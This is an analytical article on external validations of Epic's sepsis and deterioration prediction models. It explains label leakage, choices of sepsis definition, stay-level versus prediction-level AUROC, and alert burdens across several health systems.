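The AUROC was highest for SEP-1, even though the hospital had trained its copy of the model on Sepsis-3 cases. One likely reason is that the model had more time to score SEP-1 patients before time zero. At four scores an hour, the typical SEP-1 patient had about 23 scores by then, compared with about seven for the typical patient under the CDC's rule, and later scores use more laboratory results. The SEP-1 patients were also sicker (21.9% died in hospital, compared with 18.7% under the CDC's rule), and very sick patients are easier to tell from the rest.

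The definitions rank differently by PPV, with Sepsis-3 well ahead, partly because more than twice as many patients meet Sepsis-3 as meet SEP-1. A vendor could truthfully report an AUROC of 0.94, and a hospital a PPV of 5.9%, for the same software in the same months.

The choice of patients matters as much as the choice of definition. About two-thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, very few of whom had sepsis under any definition. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, version 2's AUROC falls by 0.10 to 0.16, and under the CDC's definition it is not far above Michigan's result for version 1. This is a harder test, because nearly everyone in the group is ill enough to need a hospital bed.

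### How a model can repeat the clinician's suspicion

A model can have a high AUROC without giving any warning. For example, a program could score each patient 1 if a doctor has ordered antibiotics and 0 otherwise. On the invented ward of 1,000 patients with 70 sepsis cases, suppose doctors order antibiotics for 65 of the 70 and for 93 of the other 930. The program's sensitivity is then 93% and its specificity is 90%. The AUROC of a score with only two values is the average of those two figures, which is 0.91 here. That is higher than most published results for Epic's models, even though the program flags patients only after a doctor has ordered antibiotics for them.

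Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer leaks into the prediction. In a real model, one source is inputs that record clinicians' decisions, such as the antibiotic orders in version 1. If a doctor orders antibiotics at 10:00, the score can jump at 10:15, and the alert that follows counts as a success in any study whose time zero comes later. The other source is scores recorded after treatment began. If a study includes them, the laboratory results and extra measurements that come with treatment will raise the AUROC even when no input is an order. In both cases, the model looks more accurate without giving anyone an earlier warning.

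Kamran and colleagues measured how much of version 1's accuracy came from this in the second Michigan study, which covered 77,582 stays between 2018 and 2020, including 3,766 with sepsis. They took the highest score in each stay before a cut-off, then moved the cut-off earlier. They treated orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or lactate tests as evidence that a clinician already suspected sepsis.

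| Scores counted | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 |
| Also before the first order for fluids | 0.61 |
| Also before the first order for antibiotics or fluids | 0.55 |
| Also before the first order for a blood culture | 0.53 |
| Also before the first order for a lactate test or blood culture | 0.49 |
| Also before the first of any of the four | 0.47 |

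With every score included, version 1 flagged 79% of the septic patients. It flagged 38% before they met the criteria and 20% before a clinician had placed any of the four orders. PPV fell from 16% to 8% and then to 5%. In 85% of the septic stays, a clinician placed at least one of the four orders before the patient met the criteria, most often for a lactate test. This may be partly because Medicare's measure gives hospitals a reason to treat early. The second row shows the usual way to test a sepsis model, but it still includes many scores from patients whom doctors had begun to treat.

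However, the table exaggerates the change. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours and septic patients for 268. When all scores are counted, septic patients have about three times as long to reach a high one, which raises the model's measured performance. When only scores from before the sepsis criteria were met are counted, septic patients have a median of five hours while the others still have their whole stay, which lowers it. This imbalance may be why the last figure, 0.47, is slightly below chance. It is safer to read it as no sign of skill than as proof that the model ranked patients backwards.

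Early predictions also have less data to draw on. Septic patients' records held a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders at the time of the first order suggesting that doctors suspected sepsis, against 79 when the patients met the sepsis criteria. To separate this effect from leakage, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the same two cut-offs, a drop of 0.09, while version 1 fell by 0.15. Roughly three-fifths of version 1's decline would therefore be expected from any model that had to predict so early. The remaining 0.06 is a rough estimate of how much version 1 depended on doctors' orders.

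The simple model's results are perhaps more troubling for the field than for Epic. It was almost as accurate as a commercial product used at hundreds of hospitals when predicting sepsis before patients met the criteria, and neither was useful before treatment began.

### Version 1 against the older scores

A study at a second health system found the same delay using a different definition. In *Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA*, Schertz and colleagues studied 60,507 admissions to five hospitals of Wake Forest Baptist Health in North Carolina in 2019 and 2020. Excluding patients with COVID-19, they identified 1,324 septic patients by the CDC's rule. Because antibiotic orders raise version 1's score, they set time zero one scoring interval (15 minutes) before the first order for antimicrobials or blood cultures. They then checked when each tool reached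 its threshold, which was a score of 8 for version 1.

| | Version 1 | SIRS | qSOFA | SOFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached threshold by time zero | 19.7% | 43.3% | 24.8% | 37.3% |
| Reached it later | 65.5% | 52.0% | 57.3% | 60.0% |
| Never reached it | 14.8% | 4.8% | 17.8% | 2.7% |
| Median delay after time zero | 68 min | 7 min | 74 min | 28 min |

Version 1 eventually flagged 85% of these patients, but only a fifth of them before a doctor acted. The Michigan figures were similar, at 79% and 20%. This agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone because the two studies used different hospitals, thresholds and criteria for sepsis.

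SIRS was faster, although it is decades old and a nurse can work it out from a chart. Its speed does not make it a better alert, because over the whole stay it also flagged 58% of the patients without sepsis, compared with 27% for version 1, and a rule that flags most patients will catch many septic patients early by chance. Hospitals can make version 1 faster too by lowering its threshold, but this also produces more false alarms. At a threshold of 10, version 1 was more specific, but it reached the threshold by time zero in only 12.9% of the septic patients. All four tools trade speed against false alarms, including version 1, which had far more inputs than the others.

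### Version 2 before treatment

Version 2 performs much better with an earlier time zero. When Wong and colleagues moved time zero back to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 across their four health systems, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Among the septic patients the model flagged in time, its median lead over the clinician was between 1.4 and 7.1 hours.

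Dutta and colleagues' results are harder to interpret. For Sepsis-3, the AUROC did not fall when they counted only scores from before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic order, but it dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order. They nevertheless conclude that accuracy did not fall significantly before clinical recognition. That is fair for cultures and antibiotics but not for lactate, which was the most common first order at Michigan.

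The drop may not be due to leakage. A second measure, which summarises PPV across all thresholds, rose from 0.24 to 0.38 at the same cut-off. If the model had only lost information, that measure should have fallen too. Its rise suggests that the cut-off changed the mix of patients, leaving a group in which sepsis was more common and the patients without it were also quite ill. The AUROC fell to the same 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, with no change in the cut-off. In Wong and colleagues' study, the lactate cut-off lowered the AUROC by 0.02 at most. On balance, the evidence suggests that version 2 copies clinicians much less than version 1 did, but the lactate result is a reason for each hospital to check.

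### How much of the gap the definition explains

Epic objected to the low threshold and the lack of tuning, Jercich reported. It did not defend itself on the definition of sepsis, although Singh's remark about "onset and timing" can suggest that the dispute was only about definitions. The later studies make it possible to test that idea against Michigan's gap of 0.13 to 0.20.

At Mass General Brigham, changing the definition of sepsis moved version 2's AUROC by 0.09, about half the gap, with the same patients and software. Version 1 could be more sensitive to the definition. Dutta and colleagues cite a study by Cull and colleagues in which version 1 reached 0.83, the top of Epic's range, when billing codes defined sepsis. But those patients came from another hospital, so the billing codes may not explain the higher score.

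The choice of which scores to count had a larger effect. At Michigan, the same model on the same patients had an AUROC of 0.87 when scores from after the onset of sepsis were included and 0.62 when they were excluded. That difference of 0.25 is larger than the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's. If Epic's test included even some scores from after a clinician had acted, the two sets of figures are easy to reconcile.

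Epic dated the onset of sepsis to the clinician's intervention. If it counted only scores from before that point, the gap is harder to explain, because version 1's AUC before such interventions was only 0.47 to 0.55 at Michigan. To account for the gap, Epic's billing codes would have had to select patients whose sepsis was much easier to predict. Outside scientists cannot easily check which scores Epic used.

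Definitions and timing could therefore explain all of the gap at Michigan, but other problems remain. Version 1's AUROC varied by 0.19 between health systems under a single definition. False alarms outnumbered true ones under every definition Dutta and colleagues tried, even with the better model, and no threshold brought that model's PPV above 50%. Above all, a new definition cannot make an alert useful if the alert arrives after the doctor's order. An Epic spokesperson told TechTarget that the model was meant to find harder-to-recognise patients early. Version 1 failed at Kamran and colleagues' final cut-off, which is the closest anyone has come to testing it for that purpose.

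### Septic patients whom nobody treated

An alert could most help patients whose sepsis everyone overlooks, but most definitions exclude them. Sepsis-3 and the Adult Sepsis Event both require a culture and antibiotics, and a billing code requires a diagnosis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis included no cases of untreated sepsis.

If the doctor of the woman with the cough had blamed her heart and ordered neither a culture nor antibiotics, she would not have counted as a sepsis case under Sepsis-3, even if she died of it. An alert at 11:00 would have counted as a false alarm, and a low score all day would have counted as correct.

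Counting only the patients whom doctors treated can reverse a comparison between two models. Imagine 100 septic patients, of whom doctors treat 90 and overlook 10. Model A flags 60 of the treated patients and none of the overlooked ones. Model B flags 55 of the treated patients and all 10 of the overlooked ones. In a study that uses Sepsis-3, only the 90 treated patients count as septic, so the measured sensitivity is 67% for A and 61% for B. The true figures are 60% and 65%. Model A would look better in the study even though it adds less to what doctors already know, and a developer who trains on the same labels will tend to build a similar model.

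Kamran and colleagues' data give a rough idea of how many such patients there are. Their definition could count a patient as septic on SIRS signs and organ failure alone, with no order from a doctor. Of their 3,766 septic stays, 228 (6%) had no order for antibiotics, fluids, cultures or lactate. Some of these patients probably had no infection, since SIRS and organ failure have many causes. Others may have had sepsis that nobody noticed, and these data don't show which patients were which. The accepted way to tell them apart is for physicians to read the charts, including those of patients who never received a culture or an antibiotic. That takes far more work than running a query. Dutta and colleagues checked their automated definitions by hand on 35 of nearly 200,000 records.

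## The second version: local retraining, and accuracy per stay or per alert

Epic began work on a replacement for its sepsis model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, according to a company statement in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review). Epic says customers received the new version in August 2022, while Dutta and colleagues date the release to November.

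### What Epic changed

Version 1 has one fixed weight for each input, so a pulse of 110 adds the same number of points for every patient. The decision trees in version 2 can weigh the same pulse differently depending on the rest of the record. For example, a tree might use the pulse only if the temperature is abnormal. Version 2 has 66 inputs, chosen from 900 candidates (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*).

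Epic also changed what the model predicts, from cases that hospitals billed as sepsis to cases that meet the Sepsis-3 criteria. The company told Becker's Hospital Review that Sepsis-3 did not exist when it developed the first model. The training records, from 2013 to 2015, predate the definition, but Sepsis-3 was published in 2016, two years before Epic released version 1.

The other two changes appear in company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. Epic made the model rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics and began recommending that each hospital train the model on its own data before using it on patients. The inputs that Dutta and colleagues list include medications and procedures, so the model still receives some information about clinicians' decisions.

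Because Epic made all these changes together, a comparison of the two versions cannot show which of them mattered most.

### How a hospital retrains the model

Mass General Brigham retrained its copy of the model before Dutta and colleagues tested it. Epic supplied the list of inputs, the type of model and the settings that control how its decision trees grow. Hospital staff then matched each input to the right field in their own records, which can differ from the fields at the three health systems where Epic first developed the model. They labelled about 250,000 visits from January to May 2023 by the Sepsis-3 criteria and fitted new trees to them. If sepsis was as common then as in the later test, those visits included about 7,000 cases.

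Retraining can correct for differences in what the same data mean at different hospitals. If one emergency department measures lactate in nearly everyone and another measures it only when a doctor suspects sepsis, simply having a lactate result is a warning sign in the second department. The model can use missing values without filling them in, so trees fitted to local records can pick up this difference, unlike a formula with the same weights everywhere.

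Other problems remain after retraining. If a blood test comes back two hours after arrival, no model can use it in the first hour. Retraining also cannot make very sick patients easier to tell apart. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC for sepsis within eight hours of a score was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care, even though the hospitals had trained the model on their own patients.

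Retraining may make one problem worse. Sepsis-3 counts only patients who received cultures and antibiotics. If a hospital's doctors tend to overlook sepsis in elderly patients without a fever, those patients will count as free of sepsis, and a model retrained on the hospital's records will learn to give similar patients low scores. A model trained elsewhere might have avoided that mistake, although it would reflect the habits of other doctors.

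Small hospitals also lack the data. The two smallest hospitals in Dutta and colleagues' study had 102 Sepsis-3 cases between them in five and a half months. At that rate they would need more than thirty years to collect 7,000. They used the copy trained on their whole network, but an isolated rural hospital has no such network. The copy's AUROC at the two hospitals was 0.89, about the same as at the large academic hospitals.

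It is still unclear how much retraining improves accuracy. All four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study had retrained the model, and the researchers say they cannot comment on how it performs without retraining. Tuttle and colleagues tested the version without local retraining, but at different hospitals. Running the retrained and non-retrained copies on the same patients would test the difference directly.

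### Four health systems

Wong and colleagues studied 227,091 visits, of which 7,401 (3.3%) involved sepsis. Emory contributed two months of data from six hospitals, and Oregon contributed more than seventeen months from one hospital. Michigan and MetroHealth also contributed data from one hospital each. To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model flagged 60% of septic patients before they met the Sepsis-3 criteria.

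| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Visits with sepsis | 1,345 | 2,326 | 1,880 | 1,850 |
| Sepsis beginning in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
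| Median lead time | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Septic patients excluded in the first hour | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

This time the developer's figures held up. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites, and only Michigan fell below that range, by 0.01. Wong and colleagues got Epic's range from two of its employees in a Microsoft Teams meeting. Dutta and colleagues give the range as 0.84 to 0.88 and add that Epic reported a PPV of 14% to 20% at the same sensitivity, which means that at least four in five alerts were false in Epic's own tests too.

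Version 2 was more accurate than version 1 at every site and every threshold. The comparison favors version 2, because the researchers judged both models by Sepsis-3, the definition used to train version 2, while version 1 was trained on billing codes. But version 2 also did better when they counted only scores from before a clinician's first order, which is harder to explain by the choice of definition. A hospital still using version 1 has good reason to expect an improvement from switching.

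Retraining does not put scores on a common scale. A score of 14 at Michigan caught the same share of septic patients as a score of 37 at Emory. Epic recommends 25 as a starting point, according to Tuttle and colleagues. That threshold would have caught fewer than 60% of the septic patients at Michigan and more than 60% at the other three systems, with more false alarms. A hospital that copied another's threshold could easily end up with an alert that fires far too rarely or far too often.

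The sensitivity of 60% also excludes the patients in the table's last row, who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour and without a blood count. If these patients are counted as missed, the share flagged in time falls from 60% to 42% at Michigan, 51% at Oregon, 54% at Emory and 48% at MetroHealth. Many of them were probably so ill on arrival that staff needed no alert, but that should not be counted as a success of the model.

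Wong and colleagues suggest that version 2 is better at predicting sepsis that begins outside the hospital. Emory and MetroHealth, where most cases began in the emergency department, had the highest AUROCs. This fits the results at Mass General Brigham, where accuracy was highest in the emergency department, lower on the wards and lowest in intensive care.

One weakness of the study is that clinicians saw the alerts, which may have prompted some of the orders that count towards a Sepsis-3 diagnosis. The effect was probably small, because sepsis was about as common after the switch as before it and all four systems had previously used alerts from version 1.

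### Why scoring whole stays can flatter a model

The AUROCs in the table come from a stay-level evaluation, which uses only each patient's highest score. Staff, however, see a new score every 15 minutes. A prediction-level evaluation assesses each of those scores, counting a high score as correct if sepsis follows within a set time and a low score as correct if it does not.

A small invented example shows how far the two can differ. Its model scores each patient once an hour, which keeps the numbers low.

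| Patient | Length of stay | Hours with an alert | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 days | 3, 4, 5 and 26 | At hour 30 |
| B, C and D | 3 hours each | None | No |
| E | 2 days | 6 different hours | No |

The model does well when measured per stay. It flags patient A before sepsis begins, does not flag B, C or D, and raises one false alarm, for E. Its sensitivity is 100% and its specificity is 75%, with one false alarm for each true one.

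Per-alert accuracy counts every alert, and an alert is correct only if sepsis follows within eight hours. Patient A's alert at hour 26 is correct, but the three earlier ones are false, as are all six of patient E's. That makes nine false alerts for one true alert. The model also scored patient A eight times in the eight hours before sepsis began, and only one of those scores was high, so sensitivity is one in eight.

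The stay-level result is better partly because the researcher uses hindsight. Someone who knows that sepsis began at hour 30 can pick out the alert at hour 26 and ignore the other three, which the nurse who answered the alert at hour 3 could not do. Counting by stay also treats E's six alerts as only one error, although each interrupted somebody.

Patients B, C and D improve the result in another way, because they went home before the model had much chance to be wrong about them. This effect can make a useless model look good. Suppose a program that generates random numbers scores a septic patient 32 times in the eight hours before sepsis, and another patient 16 times in a four-hour visit. Each of the 48 numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the septic patient has the higher maximum in 32 cases out of 48, and the AUROC is 0.67.

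Long stays can also lower a model's AUROC. If the second patient stays two days and receives 192 scores, the same program has an AUROC of 32 ÷ 224, or 0.14. Long stays without sepsis probably lowered version 1's results in Kamran and colleagues' study. Among Wong and colleagues' sites, the typical patient received 93 scores at Michigan and 11 at MetroHealth, so shorter visits could explain some of MetroHealth's higher AUROC. They are unlikely to explain most of it, because the gap is just as wide when each score counts separately (0.75 at Michigan and 0.86 at MetroHealth for sepsis within four hours).

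The two kinds of evaluation can give similar AUROCs. *Recurrent Neural Network on PICTURE Model* (2024) reports an AUROC of 0.84 for single observations and 0.83 for whole stays for a model that predicts deterioration. But the model's average precision, which summarises PPV across all thresholds, was 0.13 for observations and 0.37 for stays, mainly because deterioration followed fewer than 1% of the observations but occurred in 5% of the stays.

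### Version 2 at Tufts Medicine

Tuttle and colleagues applied both methods to version 2 at Tufts Medicine, a network of three hospitals in the Boston area. Their preprint covers 31,951 emergency visits and hospital stays between August and October 2024, 1,049 of which involved sepsis. The model ran in silent mode, without local retraining, and the researchers used Epic's suggested threshold of 25.

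The stay-level evaluation used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, or the highest score of the whole stay for patients who never had sepsis. The AUROC was 0.86, sensitivity was 62% and PPV was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one. These results varied with age. Among patients over 69, who had more than half of the sepsis cases, the AUROC was 0.75 and the model flagged about a third of those without sepsis. Among the youngest patients, it flagged fewer than 1% of those without sepsis but missed almost two-thirds of the cases.

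For the prediction-level evaluation, they started two hours after admission and moved forward one hour at a time. At each hour, they took every patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. They calculated an AUROC for each hour, then averaged the AUROCs, giving more weight to hours with more patients. The average AUROC was 0.62 and the PPV was 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

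An AUROC of 0.62 is about what Michigan's researchers found for version 1 at stay level, and far below the other prediction-level results for version 2. Wong and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four hours and 0.75 to 0.85 within twelve. Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 within eight. In those two studies, the AUROC was 0.03 to 0.08 lower for single scores than for whole stays. At Tufts, it was 0.24 lower.

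The most likely explanation is that Tuttle and colleagues compared patients only with others who had been in the hospital for the same length of time. A pooled AUROC combines scores from all hours, so it also compares a patient who has just arrived with one on the fourth day of a stay. New arrivals are at much higher risk. At Tufts, 72% of sepsis cases began within 12 hours of admission. The model's scores follow the same pattern. In the first two hours, 13.6% were at or above the threshold, compared with no more than 2.9% later. Giving new arrivals higher scores by itself raises a model's pooled AUROC.

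Suppose a program uses only the time since arrival, which staff already know. It gives every patient a high score in the first hours and a low score afterwards. Sepsis soon follows 100 of its 1,000 early scores and 90 of its 9,000 later ones. Pooling all the scores and counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.72. Comparing scores only within the same period makes every comparison a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5.

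Tuttle and colleagues' weighting lowers the figure further. A pooled AUROC gives the early hours heavy weight because most of the septic patients' scores come from them. The Tufts average weights each hour by the number of patients present, even if very few of them are about to develop sepsis. This gives more influence to the late hours, when cases are rare and probably harder to predict.

Tufts also had not retrained the model, and its researchers identified organ failure by a rise in qSOFA, the short bedside score, whereas Wong and colleagues used the full SOFA. Tuttle and colleagues expect that retraining would have improved their results, but the lack of it probably does not explain most of the gap, because the stay-level AUROC at Tufts is within the range of the four retrained systems. The time limit matters even less, because Michigan's AUROC was 0.75 whether the limit was four or twelve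 hours.

The better figure depends on the decision. A team watching a whole hospital from a central office has to choose among newly admitted patients and those who have been there longer, and the pooled AUROC describes that task fairly well. A triage nurse compares people who arrived during the same hour. The Tufts method is closer to that task, although it leaves out the first two hours, when triage takes place.

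The stay-level AUROC does not measure how many alerts staff receive, and Wong and colleagues' version counts very early alerts as fully correct. At Oregon, a quarter of the septic patients whom the model flagged had first reached the threshold more than 81 hours before sepsis. An alert that early may reflect general frailty more than an approaching infection. Prediction-level methods count such an alert as false, but they also count a useful warning as false if it comes an hour earlier than the chosen limit allows. They give the most weight to patients who stay longest, because those patients have the most scores.

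### How many alerts for each case

The studies agree much more closely on false alarms than on the AUROC. Wong and colleagues took the thresholds that gave 60% sensitivity per stay and calculated how many high scores staff would have to deal with for each one followed by sepsis.

| Sepsis begins within | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
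| 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| The rest of the stay | 8 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

With a limit of 12 hours, the range is 21 to 35 alerts. At Tufts, with a limit of eight hours and almost the same stay-level sensitivity, the figure was 25 (24 false alerts and one true one). Two research teams using different methods, one with local retraining and one without, found a similar burden.

Wong and colleagues call these numbers alerts per case of sepsis, but they are alerts per correct alert. A patient whose score stays above the threshold for the last hour before sepsis produces four correct alerts for one case. If that were typical, Michigan's staff would get 140 alerts for each case within 12 hours, unless the software suppressed repeats.

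The workload looks less alarming when counted in patients instead of alerts. The stay-level figures imply that the model flagged about 51 new patients a day at Michigan, of whom roughly seven later developed sepsis. At MetroHealth it flagged about 14 a day, of whom three later developed sepsis. A team could review 14 patients a day. Wong and colleagues therefore suggest using the longer time limit for measures that last a whole stay, such as adding a patient to a watchlist. They also suggest having a nurse check flagged patients at the bedside before anyone starts treatment.

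Raising the threshold reduces the alert burden but misses more cases. For patients admitted from Mass General Brigham's emergency departments, the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms was 18, twice the best threshold for all visits. At 18, the model still flagged 36% of the admitted patients, with a PPV of 19.5%.

Other models have the same problem. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) includes a test of the Advanced Alert Monitor, which estimates every hour the risk that a patient will deteriorate within 12 hours. At a threshold of 1% risk, about one alert in 42 was correct. Raising the threshold to 2% cut the number of alerts by 65%, and about one in 24 of the remaining alerts was correct, but it also removed 38% of the correct alerts.

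### Muting repeated alerts

Hospitals can reduce repeated alerts by muting the alert for some hours after it fires, though this does not make the first alert more accurate. Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute. The number of alerts fell substantially, but most of those that remained were still false.

At Tufts, an eight-hour mute lowered the prediction-level AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. Tuttle and colleagues think that early false alerts block later ones when they are needed. Suppose a patient arrives at 8:00 with a fast pulse and triggers an alert at 8:30. The doctor finds no sign of infection and dismisses it. The mute blocks further alerts until 16:30, but the patient's breathing has worsened by noon, and sepsis begins at 15:00. The model may have produced high scores from noon onwards without anyone seeing them. Since the scores are highest just after arrival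 and most cases begin within 12 hours, this could happen often.

An alert that is muted after it first fires can still be useful, despite the figure of 0.53. If the doctor had started treatment in response to the first alert, the muting would not have harmed the patient. Muting never removes a patient's first alert, so it cannot reduce the number of septic patients flagged at some point before onset, but it does remove a second chance to notice them. A hospital could limit that loss by letting the alert return early when the score rises sharply or a new laboratory result arrives, but neither study tested such a rule.

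### Sepsis Watch at Summa Health

Duke University's Sepsis Watch offers a comparison from outside Epic. It is a recurrent neural network, which processes a patient's measurements in the order they arrive. Duke trained it on its own patients from October 2014 to December 2015 and has used it in routine care since November 2018. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it on 205,005 visits to four Summa Health emergency departments in Ohio in 2020 and 2021.

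Their preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, gives the results for each department:

| Emergency department | Visits | Sepsis rate | AUROC | PPV at 60% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akron City | 121,131 | 3.8% | 0.92 | 24% |
| Barberton | 48,244 | 3.7% | 0.91 | 23% |
| Wadsworth | 12,737 | 1.9% | 0.93 | 20% |
| Green | 22,893 | 1.0% | 0.96 | 16% |

The model remained accurate in another state, five years after its training data ended and during a pandemic. Its AUROC varied by only 0.05 between departments, compared with 0.18 for version 1 of Epic's model across the nine hospitals that Lyons and colleagues studied. It is hard to say how much accuracy the model lost in the move, if any, because the preprint gives its AUROC at Duke as 0.88, 0.94 and 0.83 in different places. The AUROCs for all four Summa departments were above the two lower figures, but only Green's was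 above 0.94.

Several features of the test made it easier than the tests of Epic's models. It covered only patients who came through an emergency department, and only their first 36 hours, so it left out most of the sepsis that begins on a ward. Valan and colleagues also excluded patients who met the criteria within an hour of arrival. They defined sepsis by two SIRS signs, a blood culture order and organ damage. At Mass General Brigham, version 2 had its highest AUROC, 0.94, under a similar definition. Most of the researchers worked at Duke, which built the model, or at the company Cohere Med, so the external test was not independent.

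Wong and colleagues write that version 2 generally has a lower AUROC than models such as Sepsis Watch, but the published figures don't show which is better. At 60% sensitivity, PPV was 16% to 24% for Sepsis Watch at Summa and 13% to 26% for version 2, so staff would have had to check about the same number of flagged patients for each true case with either model.

The expected workload at Summa was still modest. With an eight-hour mute after each alert, the Akron City department would have received 14 alerts a day at a threshold that caught 55% of septic patients, and 29 a day at one that caught 84%. The preprint's text gives seven a day at 60% sensitivity, which cannot be right, because the department saw more than six septic patients a day and catching 60% of them at a PPV of 24% takes about 16 alerts.

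Summa's results also weaken the argument that every hospital must retrain a model before using it. Valan and colleagues point out that retraining requires extra expertise, staff and computing equipment, which many community hospitals do not have. A model that works without retraining would be easier to adopt, though the hospital would still need to test it on local patients and choose a threshold. Valan and colleagues recommend doing this in a silent trial, in which front-line clinicians check whether the model flags the right patients for review. They did not run Epic's model on the same visits, because that would have required further contracts and possibly fees.

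## Deterioration scores and the vendor's other models

Epic also offers hospitals models that predict general deterioration, readmission, death and missed appointments. Patel and colleagues at Northwell Health in New York searched for peer-reviewed external validations of Epic's models published between January 2018 and August 2025. They found 22 studies covering 34 sites and about 2.3 million patients, many of them counted once for each hospital stay. Five models had at least two studies each, enough to calculate a pooled AUROC.

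| Model | Outcome | Studies | Pooled AUROC | Range of results | Epic's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration Index | Intensive care or death | 7 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 | 0.80 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | Sepsis | 3 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 | 0.76–0.83 |
| Readmission | Unplanned return within 30 days | 5 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 | 0.73 |
| End-of-life | Death within 6 to 12 months | 3 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 | 0.89 |
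| No-show | Missed appointment | 2 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 | 0.77 |

All five pooled AUROCs are below Epic's, but by very different amounts. The gap is small for the Deterioration Index and for a model of death in intensive care. The only study of the intensive care model, at the Mayo Clinic, reported an AUROC of 0.89, against Epic's 0.90. The gaps are much larger for the no-show, end-of-life and sepsis models.

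In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, an Epic spokesperson replied that the studies had mostly tested first-generation models and that some current models can be adapted to a hospital's own patients. Both points are correct, and version 2 of the sepsis model did better than version 1. But they don't explain why Epic's figures for the first generation were higher than outside researchers' figures. Not every hospital can easily adapt a model either, because Epic recommends using data from at least 35,000 hospital or emergency visits for version 2.

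### What a pooled average means

Patel and colleagues used a statistic called I² to measure how much of the variation in results between sites was not explained by chance. If a model were equally accurate everywhere, small samples would still produce slightly different results, but I² would be close to zero. It was at least 93% for all five models.

A high I² shows that the differences between studies are real, but it doesn't measure their size. Large studies have little random error, so even a modest difference between them produces a high I². The two no-show studies differ by only 0.07 and have an I² of 98.6%. The Deterioration Index results differ by as much as 0.22 but have a slightly lower I² of 97.2%.

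When sites differ this much, the pooled mean is a poor guide to how the model will perform at any one hospital. The 95% confidence interval for the Deterioration Index runs from 0.77 to 0.80, but eight of the fifteen results behind it fall outside that range. The interval shows how precisely the researchers know the average, but a hospital considering the model needs to know how far its own result might be from that average.

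The averages also depend on which patients researchers studied. Three of the seven readmission results come from unusual settings: a Swiss hospital, cancer patients, and patients receiving intravenous antibiotics at home. Patel and colleagues had serious concerns about bias in all three. The other four results, from three hospitals near Duke University and one system in Denver, have a simple average of 0.73, the same as Epic's figure. The readmission model may therefore perform as advertised on ordinary inpatients.

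The end-of-life model is harder to defend, because even the largest of three studies found an AUROC of 0.82, which is 0.07 below Epic's 0.89. That study covered 215,731 adults aged 65 or over. The other two covered about 2,200 cancer patients between them and found 0.73 and 0.71. Patel and colleagues used a random-effects average, which gives small studies nearly as much weight as large ones when results differ widely, so the two cancer studies lowered the mean to 0.76. Those two were a hard test because the model had to rank people who all had advanced cancer.

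For the no-show model, the larger study included 92,457 outpatients and found an AUROC of 0.58, not far above chance. Epic had reported 0.77.

### Two official figures for one index

The Deterioration Index dates from 2017. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, Southwell and colleagues, 2023) describes it as an ordinal logistic regression, a weighted formula for outcomes ranked by severity. Epic trained it to predict death within 38 hours or, within 12 hours, a move to intensive care or a call to an emergency team. It uses the patient's age, vital signs, nursing assessments and blood tests to calculate a score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes. Hospitals can set thresholds for medium and high risk.

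Epic's AUROC of 0.80 came from a stay-level evaluation. In late 2022 the company switched to scoring each prediction separately, because this "more accurately represents the experience clinicians have when using the model". The AUROC fell to 0.71, a drop that the new scoring method could produce without any change to the model.

Byrd and colleagues used both methods at eight Minnesota hospitals, where the index ran in silent mode in early 2021. Patel and colleagues did not include this study in their pooled analysis. The AUROC was 0.76 per prediction, better than Epic's 0.71, but 0.69 per stay, well below Epic's 0.80. The pooled 0.79 also mixes methods, because about two-thirds of its patients come from a Yale study that drew one score at random from each stay. It is fair to say that the index matches its documentation on average, but the comparison depends on which of Epic's two figures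 one uses and where the patients were.

The Minnesota results also show that an acceptable AUROC does not guarantee accurate alerts. Only 0.7% of the scores were followed by deterioration within 12 hours. At a threshold that caught half of those cases, PPV was 2.1%, so staff would have had to check 48 high scores to find one followed by deterioration. Raising the threshold until PPV reached 10% reduced sensitivity to 8%.

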